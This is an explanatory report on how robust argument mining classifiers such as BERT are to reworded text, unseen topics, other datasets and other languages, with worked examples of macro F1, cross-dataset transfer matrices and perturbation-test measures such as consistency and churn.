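# Robustness of argument mining models to reworded text and to new topics, datasets and genres

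## What argument mining does and what would make it robust

Argument mining is a branch of natural language processing that automatically detects arguments in text, their parts, and the relations between those parts. Its uses include search engines for arguments on controversial questions, writing tools for students, legal analysis and fact checking. Researchers take two approaches. Discourse-level work analyzes how the statements in a single document, such as a student essay, relate to one another. Information-seeking work collects arguments on a given topic, such as nuclear energy, from any texts that might contain them.

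Until recently, almost all argument mining systems learned from sentences labelled by hand, usually on a few topics. People then use them on other topics, other kinds of writing and rewordings of the same point. Robustness is, loosely, how much of its measured performance a system keeps on such text. Researchers ran most of the existing tests between 2020 and 2022 on BERT, a language model from 2018, so the results describe that generation of models.

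### The tasks, worked through on one paragraph

Suppose that someone in a debate on school uniforms writes this (an invented example):

> The council votes in May. Uniforms should be compulsory. They spare poorer pupils the daily comparison of clothes, but they cost families money every September.

Token-level labelling marks which words belong to an argument. In *Fine-Grained Argument Unit Recognition and Classification*, Trautmann, Daxenberger and colleagues (2019) gave annotators the template "TOPIC should be supported/opposed, because ...". A span of words is an argument if it fills the gap and leaves a grammatical sentence. Suppose the topic is school uniforms and the text is "they spare poorer pupils the daily comparison of clothes, but they cost families money every September". The first clause completes the "supported" version and is labelled PRO, the second completes the "opposed"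 version and is labelled CON, and every other word, including "but", is labelled NON.

The template is a good working definition of an argument, though people still disagree when they apply it. Three trained annotators reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.51 (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance) when told only to mark the shortest self-contained span, and 0.61 with the template.

Argument classification gives the whole sentence one label for a given topic. Stab, Miller and Gurevych (2018), in *Cross-topic Argument Mining from Heterogeneous Sources Using Attention-based Neural Networks*, define an argument as a span of text with evidence or reasoning that can support or oppose the topic. The first sentence of the example contains no argument, and neither does the second, which takes a side without giving a reason. The third contains one argument for the topic and one against, but it can have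 only one label. Trautmann and colleagues give such sentences the stance with more words, so this one, with nine words for and six against, is labelled a supporting argument. If the writer instead said that uniforms "cost families a good deal of money every single September", the count would be nine to eleven and the correct label would flip, although the meaning would be the same. Sentences like this are rare (48 of the 4,000 training sentences in one split of their corpus carry both stances), but they show that a harmless edit can change the correct label.

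The next task is to label claims and premises. *Persuasive Essays*, one of the corpora in *Tree-Constrained Graph Neural Networks For Argument Mining* (2021), consists of 402 documents in which annotators marked major claims, claims and premises. Under such a scheme, "Uniforms should be compulsory" is the claim, and the two clauses about clothes and money are premises. Argument classification discards the sentence that this scheme treats as the centre of the argument. A model trained on one kind of corpus can therefore score badly on the other even when it labels text exactly as it was trained to.

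The last step, relation prediction, determines whether one statement supports another, attacks it or has no bearing on it. The clause about clothes supports the claim, the clause about money attacks it, and the date of the vote does neither.

Robustness tests cover these tasks very unevenly. Argument classification has had the most attention, chiefly in *Generating Adversarial Examples for Topic-Dependent Argument Classification* (Mayer, Marro and colleagues, 2020) and *A Robustness Evaluation Framework for Argument Mining* (Sofi, Fortier and Cocarascu, 2022). The main source on token-level labelling is *Perturbations and Subpopulations for Testing Robustness in Token-Based Argument Unit Recognition* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2022). Sofi and colleagues knew of only two earlier robustness studies in the field, Mayer's and one on stance detection (deciding whether a text is for or against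 something). Kamp and colleagues add a third, on a reasoning task in which a system must handle a negated premise. Neither list includes a perturbation test (one that makes controlled edits to the input) for claim and premise labelling or for relation prediction. The studies of those tasks cited in these two papers and by Stab and colleagues mostly train models on one kind of text and test them on another.

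### The corpora that recur

Stab and colleagues built the UKP corpus from the top 50 Google results for each of eight topics: abortion, cloning, the death penalty, gun control, marijuana legalization, the minimum wage, nuclear energy and school uniforms. The 400 documents include news reports, editorials, blogs, forum posts and encyclopedia articles. Seven crowd workers judged each sentence. Of the 25,492 sentences, 14,353 (56%) are labeled as non-arguments, 4,944 as supporting the topic and 6,195 as opposing it. *Diversity Over Size* (2022), a study of how many topics and samples a training set needs, uses the corpus as a baseline, citing its mix of sources and its stance labels.

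IBM's evidence sentences exist in two versions, and papers often call both "the IBM corpus". *Will it Blend?* (Shnarch, Alzate and colleagues, 2018) released the first, with 5,785 Wikipedia sentences on 118 topics. Ten crowd workers voted on each sentence, and about 40% were labeled as evidence. The guidelines are stricter than the template. A sentence has to take a clear side, stand mostly on its own, and be convincing. A claim without backing does not count. "They cost families money every September" fills the template's gap but would probably fail these guidelines.

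The second version, which Ein-Dor and colleagues at IBM published in 2020, has 29,429 sentences for 221 debate proposals, called motions, such as "We should ban lotteries". Each sentence has an acceptance rate between 0 and 1 instead of a label. Sofi and colleagues chose to count every sentence above 0.5 as an argument. Some of the resulting labels don't seem to fit any definition of an argument. For example, one of their sample arguments on the motion to legalize doping in sport is a sentence about Basque regional governments introducing anti-doping measures in 1997.

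Trautmann and colleagues used their template to annotate AURC-8, a corpus of 1,000 sentences on each of the eight UKP topics. The sentences come from a web crawl of February 2016, and every token has a label. The corpus includes only sentences that an existing argument classifier selected with a confidence of at least 0.5, so it under-represents the kinds of argument that the classifier missed. Of the 8,000 sentences, 4,500 are argumentative and 3,500 are not. Kamp and colleagues reverse these totals, but their own breakdown of the argumentative sentences adds up to 4,500.

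The best-known BERT results on these corpora come from *Classification and Clustering of Arguments with Contextualized Word Embeddings* (Reimers, Schiller and colleagues, 2019). Mayer and colleagues reused its code and settings.

| Corpus | Sentences | Topics | Labels | Studies that use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UKP | 25,492 | 8 | supporting, opposing, no argument | Reimers and colleagues; Mayer and colleagues; Sofi and colleagues |
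| IBM, 2018 version | 5,785 | 118 | evidence, no evidence | Reimers and colleagues; Mayer and colleagues |
| IBM, 2020 version | 29,429 | 221 motions | acceptance rate from 0 to 1 | Sofi and colleagues; *Diversity Over Size* |
| AURC-8 | 8,000 | 8 | PRO, CON or NON for each token | Trautmann and colleagues; Kamp and colleagues |

### What goes into the model

BERT is a transformer, a neural network whose layers repeatedly update the representation of each word using the representations of all the other words in the input. Its developers first trained it on large amounts of unlabelled text, mainly by hiding words and having it predict them. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller labelled set. Reimers and colleagues joined the topic and the sentence into one input, separated by a marker, added a layer that turns the network's output at the first position into a probability for each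 label, and trained for three passes over the data. A token-level model works the same way but outputs a label at every position.

Giving a model the topic helps more on some corpora than on others. On UKP sentences about unseen topics, the larger BERT model scored 0.50 without the topic and 0.63 with it (macro F1, explained below). On the 2018 IBM sentences, its accuracy only rose from 80.2% to 81.3%. Reimers and colleagues attribute the difference to the data, since all the IBM sentences mention their topic but only a fifth of the UKP sentences do. A model may therefore be accurate on the IBM corpus while making very little use of the topic.

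A fine-tuned classifier learns the definition of an argument implicitly from thousands of labels, and after training only the topic and the sentence vary. With a large language model, the tester instead writes the definition into a prompt in ordinary language, perhaps with a few examples, and the model's weights stay fixed. The model answers in text, which the tester then has to translate into a label. *Large Language Models in Argument Mining* (Li, Schlegel and colleagues, 2025) describes the field's shift from task-specific classifiers to prompting. Prompting makes the definition quicker to change, since rewriting an instruction takes minutes and relabelling a corpus takes months, but the wording of the instruction can also alter the result.

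### Macro F1 on ten sentences

Most of the studies report macro F1, which averages the F1 scores for each label, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. Suppose six of ten sentences are non-arguments, two support the topic and two oppose it. A model labels all six non-arguments correctly. It labels one supporting sentence correctly and the other as a non-argument. It labels one opposing sentence as supporting and the other as a non-argument.

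| | No argument | Supporting | Opposing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences with this label | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Times the model predicts it | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Correct predictions | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Precision (correct ÷ predicted) | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Recall (correct ÷ sentences) | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0 |
| F1 | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0 |

F1 combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R). The macro F1 is (0.86 + 0.50 + 0)/3, or 0.45, while the accuracy is 70%. If the model correctly labels the opposing sentence that it had labeled as no argument, accuracy rises to 80% and macro F1 to 0.70. The two measures also differ on real data. The BERT model of Sofi and colleagues reached 83.4% accuracy and a macro F1 of 71% on the 2020 IBM version.

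The number of labels also changes the score. Trautmann and colleagues report 0.62 for their best token-level model on unseen topics with three labels, and 0.77 for the same predictions when PRO and CON count as one label. This makes it easy to misread comparisons across papers. Stab and colleagues reached 0.66 on unseen UKP topics with an older type of network, and a year later Reimers and colleagues reached 0.63 with BERT. The lower score doesn't mean BERT performed worse, because the earlier experiment used two labels and the later one used three.

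### Three demands under one word

*Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2021) defines robustness broadly enough to cover reworded text and new topics, datasets and genres. A model f is trained on pairs of inputs and labels from a distribution D, then tested on pairs (x′, y′) from a different distribution D′. Its robustness is its performance on D′, for instance the probability that f(x′) = y′. The kind of robustness being measured depends on how D′ differs from D, and for argument mining three cases are worth separating.

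A robust model should, among other things, keep the same label when a text is reworded, for example when "spare poorer pupils" becomes "save poorer children". Wang and colleagues pair such label-preserving edits with edits that should change the label, such as removing the reason from an argument so that the remaining text no longer counts as one. The label-changing edits expose models that never change their answer, which would pass every label-preserving test.

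A second requirement is that models work on unedited text whose topic or source differs from that of the training text. New topics and new sources are easy to confuse. Trautmann and colleagues call their harder test "cross-domain", but its training and test text come from the same web crawl. They train on five topics, tune on the death penalty and test on gun control and school uniforms. This tests transfer to new topics, but it does not show how well a model would handle a new source, such as parliamentary speeches.

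Third, a robust model should resist a person who searches for a wording that fools it, such as a user who wants a post to slip past a filter. The average effect of an edit understates this risk, because the attacker needs only one edit that works. Suppose that any single edit flips 5% of predictions and that the attacker may try ten. If the edits were independent, at least one would succeed on 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, of sentences. Edits to the same sentence are not independent, so the true figure would be lower, but it can still be several times the 5% found by testing single edits.

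Robustness to one kind of change is weak evidence of robustness to another. Mayer and colleagues found that training on perturbed sentences helped BERT on familiar UKP topics but not on new ones. Wang and colleagues report that in computer vision, robustness to synthetic changes may bring little or no robustness to natural ones.

Researchers do not use the word "robustness" consistently. Mayer and colleagues define it as the ability to classify unseen text from the same domain as the training data, and they call performance on topics absent from training "generalizability". Kamp and colleagues follow Goel and co-authors, who made a testing toolkit called Robustness Gym, and count three kinds of test as tests of robustness: subpopulations (slices of the test set on which the model might do badly), perturbations, and evaluation on other existing test sets. A cross-topic score is therefore evidence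 about robustness only in the second sense.

This report uses "robustness" in the broad sense of Wang and colleagues, covering stability, transfer and resistance to attack, and specifies which of the three each result concerns. A subpopulation test is a way of analysing results and can be used for any of the three. Mayer and colleagues conclude that BERT is robust but still vulnerable to simple changes. Their finding is about stability, because adding a single meaning-preserving word changed the prediction in roughly 5 to 10% of cases. They changed one thing at a time and never searched for the most effective combination, so they did not measure resistance to a determined attacker.

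## Testing on unseen topics and unseen datasets

Two kinds of test measure how well a model performs on unedited text that differs from its training data. A cross-topic test uses a topic absent from the training data, such as nuclear energy after training on abortion and gun control. The annotation rules stay the same, and usually so does the kind of text. A cross-dataset test uses a corpus that other people collected and labelled, so topic, genre and the definition of an argument can all change at once. A cross-dataset score is probably closer to the performance users will see, but it is much harder to interpret.

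### How to run a cross-topic test

Researchers usually test a classifier on a random sample of sentences held out from training. In argument mining, this puts sentences about the same topic in both the training and the test data, which Fromm, Faerman and Seidl (2019), in *TACAM*, call the in-topic scenario. They consider the cross-topic scenario, where the test topics are absent from the training data, harder but more relevant in practice, because training data can't be expected to cover every topic users will ask about.

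On a corpus with eight topics, the full procedure is:

1. Split the sentences of every topic once, for example 80% for training and 20% for testing.
2. Pick a test topic and remove its training sentences.
3. Pick another topic for tuning, which means choosing settings such as the learning rate and deciding when to stop training.
4. Train on the remaining six topics and score the tuned model on the test sentences of the test topic.
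5. Train a comparison model that does get the test topic's training sentences, and score it on the same test sentences. The difference between the two scores is the cost of not knowing the topic.
6. Repeat until every topic has been the test topic, with several random seeds each time, and report the score for each topic along with the average.

The separate tuning topic is easy to skip, but tuning on the training topics would select the settings that work best on familiar subjects, and tuning on the test topic would mean that topic was no longer entirely new.

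Stab and colleagues introduced this kind of test to argument classification in 2018, along with the UKP corpus. They trained on seven topics, tested on the eighth, and averaged over ten runs per topic. They tested on only a fifth of the eighth topic's sentences so that the in-topic and cross-topic scores would come from the same text. Their tuning was looser than in the procedure above, because they chose the network size and learning rate once, using validation sentences from all eight topics. This may have made the cross-topic scores slightly too high.

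The study's four neural networks, which predate BERT, had an average F1 0.108 lower when the topic was new. The best network's F1 fell from 0.736 to 0.658. Its precision on the argument label rose from 0.682 to 0.749, but its recall dropped from 0.793 to 0.516. It labelled 2,662 test sentences as arguments on familiar topics and only 1,515 on new ones. A search engine built on such a model would show mostly real arguments but miss about half of those it should find.

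The best network's errors help explain why it missed half of the arguments. Stab and colleagues read 100 of the missed arguments and found that 61 made their point without mentioning the topic. The network did not connect cloning with waiting lists for organ donation, for example, or nuclear energy with working conditions in uranium mines. Of 100 sentences it wrongly labeled as arguments, 42 were off topic, and most of the rest were background information or unsupported opinions. Adding 30% of the new topic's training sentences brought recall back to 0.802, though precision fell somewhat.

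Average scores hide large differences between topics. On new topics, the same network scored 0.71 for cloning and 0.59 for school uniforms. A logistic regression that uses only which words occur scored higher on school uniforms, at 0.63. Tests on one or two topics could therefore lead to different conclusions depending on the topics chosen.

### AURC-8 on known and new topics

In 2022, Kamp and colleagues retrained the larger version of BERT on AURC-8 five times per setting, using all three labels, with gun control and school uniforms as the new topics.

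| Training and scoring | Known topics | New topics | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on tokens, F1 over tokens | 0.698 | 0.587 | 0.111 |
| Trained on tokens, F1 over sentences | 0.708 | 0.604 | 0.104 |
| Trained on whole sentences, F1 over sentences | 0.713 | 0.566 | 0.147 |

The two kinds of training work about equally well on known topics, but the token-level model's score drops less on new ones. Both columns are macro F1, but the known-topic score covers six topics and the new-topic score covers the other two, so the drop reflects any difference in difficulty between the two sets as well as the effect of novelty. I suspect difficulty explains little of it, because in Stab's in-topic results on the UKP corpus, the best network averaged 0.72 on the two new topics and 0.74 on the other six.

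Trautmann and colleagues originally reported 0.683 and 0.596 for the token-level model, close to the rerun's figures. A variant with an extra output layer, meant to stop the model from breaking segments into single words, scored 0.620 on new topics in the original paper but 0.578 in the rerun, where the standard deviation over five runs was 0.008. A gain of two or three points on new topics may therefore mean very little when only one paper reports it.

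Published splits also need checking for topic overlap. *Diversity Over Size* points out that the standard training and test sets of IAM, a corpus on 123 debate topics, share topics. A high score on this split therefore measures in-topic performance and isn't evidence of transfer to new topics, even though the corpus covers so many.

### How narrow the usual topics are

A cross-topic test shows how a model handles new topics of the kind researchers tend to choose. In *Topic Ontologies for Arguments*, Ajjour, Kiesel and colleagues (2023) surveyed 45 argument corpora, which they believed to be all those published up to 2020. They matched the topic labels, which 31 of the corpora had, by hand to three lists of contested subjects. The corpora covered 87 of the 89 topics on Debatepedia, a former debate website, 285 of the 748 topics on Wikipedia's list of controversial issues, and 77 of the 822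 detailed topics that the World Economic Forum tracks. These shares overstate coverage because a single matching label was enough to count a topic as covered.

Debatepedia leans heavily towards Western concerns, with 306 debates filed under "United States" and 12 under "Third World". Subjects that need specialist knowledge, such as mental health or international security, barely appear in the corpora. Ajjour and colleagues found that corpora with fewer topics tend to appear in more experiments. The UKP test trains a model on seven familiar public controversies and tests it on an eighth, so a good score is weak evidence of how the model would do on a subject like central bank policy.

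Some held-out topics also resemble topics in the training data. Ajjour and colleagues cite the black-market argument, which works against banning drugs or guns. The UKP corpus contains both marijuana legalization and gun control, so a model can learn this argument from one topic and be tested on it in the other. When they wrote, nobody knew whether models transfer better between related topics. A stricter test would hold out a whole group of related topics.

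*Diversity Over Size* gives some indication of how much performance a model loses when its training data covers few topics. The study built a corpus of 150 topics with 144 sentences each, following the UKP guidelines but avoiding the UKP topics. It then trained ERNIE 2.0, a network of about BERT's size, either on 17,280 sentences from 120 of these topics or on the same number from five UKP topics. On two held-out UKP topics, the model trained on 120 topics scored 0.724, slightly above the 0.698 of the model trained on UKP itself. When the study added topics without adding sentences, scores across three corpora tended to rise by at most one or two percentage points.

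### From one dataset to another

Feger, Boland and Dietze (2025), in *Limited Generalizability in Argument Mining*, ran what they describe as the field's first large-scale cross-dataset test. They started from 52 papers with datasets, published between 2008 and 2024, and kept only datasets with sentence-level labels, a two-way distinction between argument and no argument, and enough published material to rebuild them. These criteria removed 24 datasets, including AURC, which they could not rebuild from the published material. They then dropped datasets that were too small or that overlapped with others, such as earlier versions of the same corpus. The remaining 17 contain about 345,000 sentences from essays, Wikipedia, medical abstracts, earnings calls, presidential debates, online forums and Twitter.

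Feger and colleagues drew 850 arguments and 850 non-arguments from each of 17 datasets, and used 60% for training, 20% for tuning and 20% for testing. They fine-tuned four models: BERT, its variants RoBERTa and DistilBERT, and WRAP, which had extra pre-training intended to help it recognize arguments across topics. They trained each model on one dataset at a time and tested it on all 17. The results form a 17 by 17 matrix, with training sets in the rows and test sets in the columns. The 17 diagonal cells are in-dataset scores, and the other 272 measure transfer to a different dataset. Repeating everything three times with new samples made almost no difference.

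When models were trained and tested on the same dataset, the mean macro F1 was 0.79. Of the transfers to a different dataset, 97% scored below that mean, 62% scored under 0.65, and 8% scored under 0.5, the expected score for random guessing on a balanced two-label test. These figures use the best of the four models for each pair of datasets, so a single model used throughout would probably score somewhat lower. The transfer scores are also slightly inflated because Feger and colleagues tuned the settings on sentences from the target dataset.

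The 97% makes transfer look worse than it is, because the 0.79 is an average over easy and hard datasets. On eight of the 17, even a model trained on the dataset itself scores lower. The best in-dataset score on a corpus of Wikipedia discussion pages is 0.65, so a model transferred to that corpus would almost certainly score below 0.79. The 62% is better evidence, since a model trained on the dataset itself can score at least 0.65 on all 17. To measure the loss for one pair, a tester should compare the transfer score with the diagonal cell in the same column, which uses the same test sentences.

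Another reason to treat the matrix with caution is that each source model was trained on only 1,020 sentences. In *Diversity Over Size*, RoBERTa needed 4,320 training sentences to come within 5% of its best score on new topics, so models trained on full corpora might transfer somewhat better than those in the matrix.

Some models performed well on datasets they were not trained on. BERT trained on SciARK, a corpus of scientific abstracts, scored 0.82 on AbstRCT, a corpus of medical abstracts. On CE, a set of Wikipedia sentences from IBM, models trained on IAM scored 0.76 and models trained on a collection of online debates about vaccination scored 0.79. Models trained on UKP scored above 0.75 on both AbstRCT and CE, although the three corpora differ in genre and in how they define an argument.

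WRAP also scored very well on TACO, a corpus of tweets, averaging 0.75 across the other training sets. This is weaker evidence of transfer because WRAP's pre-training contrasted inference with information, the same distinction that TACO's labels use, and Feger and Dietze created both the model and the corpus.

### Training on all the other datasets

Feger and colleagues also trained each model on 16 datasets at once and tested it on the one left out. The average scores were 0.66 for WRAP, 0.65 for RoBERTa, 0.64 for BERT and 0.63 for DistilBERT. The same models averaged 0.61, 0.57, 0.58 and 0.56 over the whole matrix, even though those averages include the diagonal, where a model is tested on the dataset it was trained on. Mixed training data therefore helps, but the experiment can't show whether variety or volume is responsible, because the combined training set is 16 times larger.

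The table lists ten of the 17 datasets, with the best of the four models for each. The last column gives the share of arguments in the full corpus before balancing.

| Dataset | Text | Trained on it | Trained on the other 16 | Loss | Arguments in full corpus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FinArg | earnings calls | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.02 | 36% |
| IAM | articles on debate topics | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.03 | 7% |
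| CMV | a Reddit debate forum | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.04 | 38% |
| CE | Wikipedia | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.08 | 2% |
| UKP | web pages | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.09 | 44% |
| Persuasive Essays | student essays | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.09 | 30% |
| AbstRCT | medical abstracts | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.15 | 15% |
| AFS | debate websites | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.24 | 83% |
| ArguminSci | computer graphics papers | 0.84 | 0.59 | 0.25 | 41% |
| AEC | a debate forum | 0.96 | 0.57 | 0.39 | 74% |

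A small loss can reflect a poor model, as on CMV, where the loss is only 0.04 because the model trained on CMV is poor to begin with. The average loss over all 17 datasets is 0.12, but it falls to 0.08 without the last three rows of the table, which account for over 40% of the total.

### Model failure or conflicting definitions

The paper's subtitle says that the models "Learn Datasets, Not Arguments", and part of the loss does seem to come from the models. When Feger and colleagues deleted function words, discourse markers and punctuation from the sentences, the transfer scores of BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT barely changed, so these models were probably relying on subject vocabulary. Subject vocabulary is a poor guide to a new dataset, because the datasets' vocabularies overlap by only 7 to 36%.

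A model can also lose points on a new dataset by correctly applying the rules it learned from the old one. The clearest case is AEC, whose labels depend on whether a sentence contains one of five markers: "so", "if", "but", "first" or "I agree that". A model trained on AEC scores 0.96 on AEC, the highest in-dataset score, and at most 0.63 on any other dataset. A model trained on the 16 other datasets scores 0.57 on AEC. Low scores in both directions are expected, because a sentence containing "if" may or may not be an argument under another dataset's definition.

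The other conflicts are less obvious. Eleven of the 17 datasets define arguments through claims, but Feger and colleagues report that the definitions of a claim differ, with some papers treating it as a stance, some as a conclusion, and others as a mixture. As in the school uniforms example, a bare claim counts as an argument in a claim-based corpus but not in UKP, while a sentence with only the reason could count as an argument in UKP but not in the claim-based corpus.

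A small calculation shows how much damage this could do. Suppose that a model makes mistakes on a share e of sentences, judged by the rules it learned, and that the old and new rules agree on a share a of sentences. With two labels, and if the mistakes have nothing to do with the disagreements, the model's accuracy under the new rules is

(1 − e)a + e(1 − a).

With e = 0.2 and a = 1, this is 80%. With a = 0.8, so that the two sets of rules disagree on one sentence in five, it falls to 68%, although the model is as good as before. These numbers are invented, but the fall is as large as the average loss in the experiment above. We would need to know a for each pair of datasets to tell how much of the real loss comes from disagreement between the rules.

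Some indirect evidence suggests that definitions matter. *Diversity Over Size* uses two corpora with the same guidelines but entirely different topics. A model trained on UKP scored 0.629 on the 150-topic corpus, compared with 0.659 for one trained on that corpus itself, and transfer from the 150-topic corpus to UKP caused no loss. Feger and colleagues single out SciARK and AbstRCT, the most successful pair in the matrix, for their genre. Both are collections of scientific abstracts with claim-based labels, and SciARK's creators had already considered transfer to AbstRCT. In both cases the texts are also similar, so this evidence can't separate the effect of definitions from that of genre.

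The pattern of errors is also inconclusive. On average, the models miss about 44% of arguments and wrongly flag 26% of non-arguments. Feger and colleagues take this as a sign that the datasets define arguments differently in practice. But Stab's networks also lost recall on new topics, where the definition stayed the same.

Relabelling would separate the two explanations. Take a model trained on dataset A and a few hundred test sentences from dataset B. Annotators who have learned A's guidelines label the B sentences again, without looking at the existing labels. The model then gets three scores:

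| Test sentences | Labels | What changes from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| from A | A's guidelines | |
| from B | A's guidelines | topic, genre and source |
| from B | B's guidelines | the definition of an argument |

The drop between the first two rows is due to the model's failure on new text, and the drop between the last two is due to the definition. Annotators disagree even when they follow the same guidelines, so a second group should also relabel the B sentences under B's guidelines. Otherwise, ordinary disagreement between annotators would look like a conflict between definitions.

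In Touché's shared task *Generalizability of Argument Identification in Context 2026*, teams run their systems on common data that includes sets called TACO-PE and TACO-USELEC. The organizers say they applied the original guidelines to these sets and documented any deviations. Judging by the names, annotators probably applied TACO's rules to student essays and US presidential debates. If so, researchers could use new genres to test a model trained on TACO without changing the definition of an argument.

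### What balanced test sets hide

Feger and colleagues drew equal numbers of arguments and non-arguments, which puts all 17 datasets on the same scale and keeps a model from scoring well by always choosing the more common label. Real collections are rarely balanced, though. In the full CE corpus, 1,546 of 86,963 sentences (1.8%) are arguments.

A model that finds 80% of arguments and wrongly flags 20% of non-arguments would have a precision, recall and macro F1 of 0.80 on a balanced test set. On the full CE corpus, it would correctly flag about 1,237 sentences and wrongly flag about 17,083, so its precision would be about 7%. Its macro F1 would fall to 0.51, while its accuracy would stay at 80%.

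In general, if a share π of sentences are arguments, and the model has recall r and false alarm rate f, its precision is

πr / (πr + (1 − π)f).

For half of the flagged CE sentences to be real arguments at the same recall, the false alarm rate would have to be about 1.4%. Precision is higher when more of the sentences are arguments, so the model in the illustration would have a precision of 95% on AFS, where 83% of sentences are arguments.

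The share of arguments, π, depends on how people collected the sentences. Search results on controversial topics, as in the UKP corpus, are rich in arguments, while CE contains long stretches of ordinary encyclopedia text. Before running a classifier on a new source, one should label a random sample to estimate π. This estimate can then be combined with the recall and false alarm rate from a balanced test, as long as those two rates also hold for the new source. Papers that report only macro F1 on balanced data don't provide these rates.

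### New genres and new languages

In the matrix, genre changes along with everything else. *Empirical Study of the Model Generalization for Argument Mining* (Alhamzeh, Egyed-Zsigmond and colleagues, 2022) compared tasks under such shifts and concluded that finding arguments seems to carry over to new domains more easily than identifying the role of each part. *From Debates to Diplomacy* (2025) stays within politics, which removes some of the differences in subject matter. It introduces a corpus of 144 UN Security Council speeches, labelled with claims, premises and the links between them, and studies argument mining across political registers, from presidential debates to diplomatic speeches.

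Translation allows a cleaner experiment, because the topics, arguments and labels can stay the same while the language changes. In *Winning with Less for Low-Resource Languages*, Jahan, Ghayoomi and Hautli-Janisz (2025) used a small English corpus of short argumentative texts and a Persian translation made by hand. They trained XLM-R, a multilingual relative of RoBERTa, to label the parts of an argument as for or against the main claim and to classify the relations between them.

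After training on English alone, the model had an F1 of 50.2% on English and 50.7% on Persian, so it was about equally weak in both languages. One likely reason is that the English corpus had 451 supporting units and only 125 opposing ones. When Jahan and colleagues added examples that large language models had written in English, F1 rose to 59.2% on English and 69.3% on Persian. It is odd that English examples helped more on Persian, but the corpus is small, so some of the difference may be chance. Adding the Persian translation of the training data instead of these examples gave an F1 of 74.8% on Persian.

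These scores measure how well a model handles a new language when the content is identical. Persian speakers writing for other Persian speakers would choose different topics and might build their arguments differently, so a test on translated text probably underestimates the drop in score on native text. The same caution applies to *Swiss4Arg* (2026), a parallel dataset for argument mining in the national languages of Switzerland. But because its content matches across languages, a drop in score from one language to another can't come from a change of topic.

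## Scoring a robustness test

Unlike tests on new topics and datasets, a perturbation test edits existing test sentences, so each edited sentence can be compared with its original. The tester can then see what happened to each prediction as well as how the average score changed. The comparison is easy to get wrong, and the most detailed published results for argument classification seem to contain such a mistake.

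### From one labelled dataset to another

Sofi and colleagues give such tests a general form. A simulation function takes a labelled dataset, which they call the seed dataset, and returns a changed dataset with labels of its own:

(S, Y′) = sim(X, Y)

Here X is a set of topic and sentence pairs, Y holds their labels, S is the set of edited pairs, and Y′ holds the correct labels after the edit. The tester scores one trained model on the original and edited datasets and records the difference. The function needs only the data, so the same edited dataset can test any model.

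The choice of Y′ determines what the test measures. One of the paper's examples, "Abortion is wrong because it is taking a human life", argues against abortion, and adding a typo doesn't change its correct label, "opposing". If a function deletes everything from "because" onwards, or pairs the sentence with the topic of the minimum wage, the correct label becomes "no argument". Three of the paper's 15 functions change the label in this way, and the other 12 are meant to preserve it.

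S and X can differ in size. The function for contractions, such as "aren't" for "are not", applies to only 5,226 of the 25,492 UKP sentences. The function that changes verb tenses creates a new sentence for every inflection of every verb, producing 201,786 sentences from the same corpus.

### Three measures

Suppose that the tester has n sentences and that the function produces one edited version of each. Write f(xᵢ) for the model's prediction on sentence i, yᵢ for the correct label, and x′ᵢ and y′ᵢ for the edited sentence and its label. Then:

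- the original accuracy A is the share of sentences with f(xᵢ) = yᵢ, and the edited accuracy A′ is the share with f(x′ᵢ) = y′ᵢ
- the accuracy drop is A − A′
- the consistency C is the share of sentences with f(x′ᵢ) = f(xᵢ)

The success rate allows for several edits of the same sentence. If the function produces m edited sentences and k of them get a different prediction from their originals, the success rate is k/m. With exactly one edit per sentence, it equals 1 − C.

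The accuracy drop doesn't show how many predictions changed, because examples the model gets right only after rewording offset those it gets wrong only after rewording. In *Launch and Iterate*, Cormier, Milani Fard and colleagues (2016) give the example of two versions of a classifier, one 90% accurate and the other 91%, that may disagree on as little as 1% of examples or as much as 19%. They call this disagreement churn. They compare two models on the same text, while a robustness test compares one model on two versions of a text, but the arithmetic is the same.

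A tester can measure consistency on any amount of unlabelled text, but it doesn't measure whether the predictions are right. It is also the wrong goal for edits that change the correct label. For those edits, Wang and colleagues define the robust response as giving the new correct label, so changing the prediction is not enough. For example, a model that switches from "supporting" to "opposing" when an argument loses its reason is still wrong.

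Consistency also depends on how close a prediction is to the decision threshold. With two labels, a fall in the model's probability from 0.51 to 0.49 counts as a change, but a fall from 0.99 to 0.55 does not. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) proposes softer versions of churn to reduce this problem.

Mayer and colleagues chose the success rate over the drop in performance because their edits produce different numbers of new sentences for different inputs, which could bias a comparison of scores. For example, a model might classify a sentence with one verb correctly and a sentence with nine verbs incorrectly. If the function makes one edited copy per verb and no prediction changes, accuracy still falls from 50% on the two originals to 10% on the ten edited sentences.

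The success rate in this case is correctly 0. But it still gives nine tenths of the weight to the longer sentence, and it counts an edit that corrects a mistake as a successful attack. Averaging over the edits of each sentence first, and then over sentences, removes the weighting problem from all three measures.

### Two typos per sentence

The BERT model that Sofi and colleagues trained on UKP had an accuracy of 71.7%. With two typos in each sentence, accuracy fell by 3.52 points, to about 68.2%. Consistency was 86.73%, so 13.27% of the predictions changed, nearly four times the drop in accuracy.

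Let a be the share of sentences that went from right to wrong, b the share that went from wrong to right, and c the share that went from one wrong label to another. If both results come from the same sentences, then, in percentage points:

a − b = 3.52

a + b + c = 13.27

If c is zero, a is about 8.4 and b about 4.9. In a sample of 1,000 sentences, the typos would then make 84 correct predictions wrong and 49 wrong ones correct. But UKP has three labels, so c may be above zero. For example, the model might label an opposing argument as supporting before the typos and as a non-argument after them. Since b can't be negative, c is at most 9.75, and at that maximum a is 3.52. So the typos turned between 3.5% and 8.4% of the predictions from correct to wrong. Publishing a, b and c separately would have removed the uncertainty.

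The IBM corpus has two labels, so c is always zero there. Two typos changed 9.68% of predictions and lowered accuracy by 4.16 points, which gives 6.9% spoiled and 2.8% repaired. The spoiled and repaired figures depend on the two measurements being compatible, which is doubtful. The IBM model looks less robust to two typos than the UKP model when judged by accuracy drop, but more robust when judged by consistency.

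### How large the drop can be

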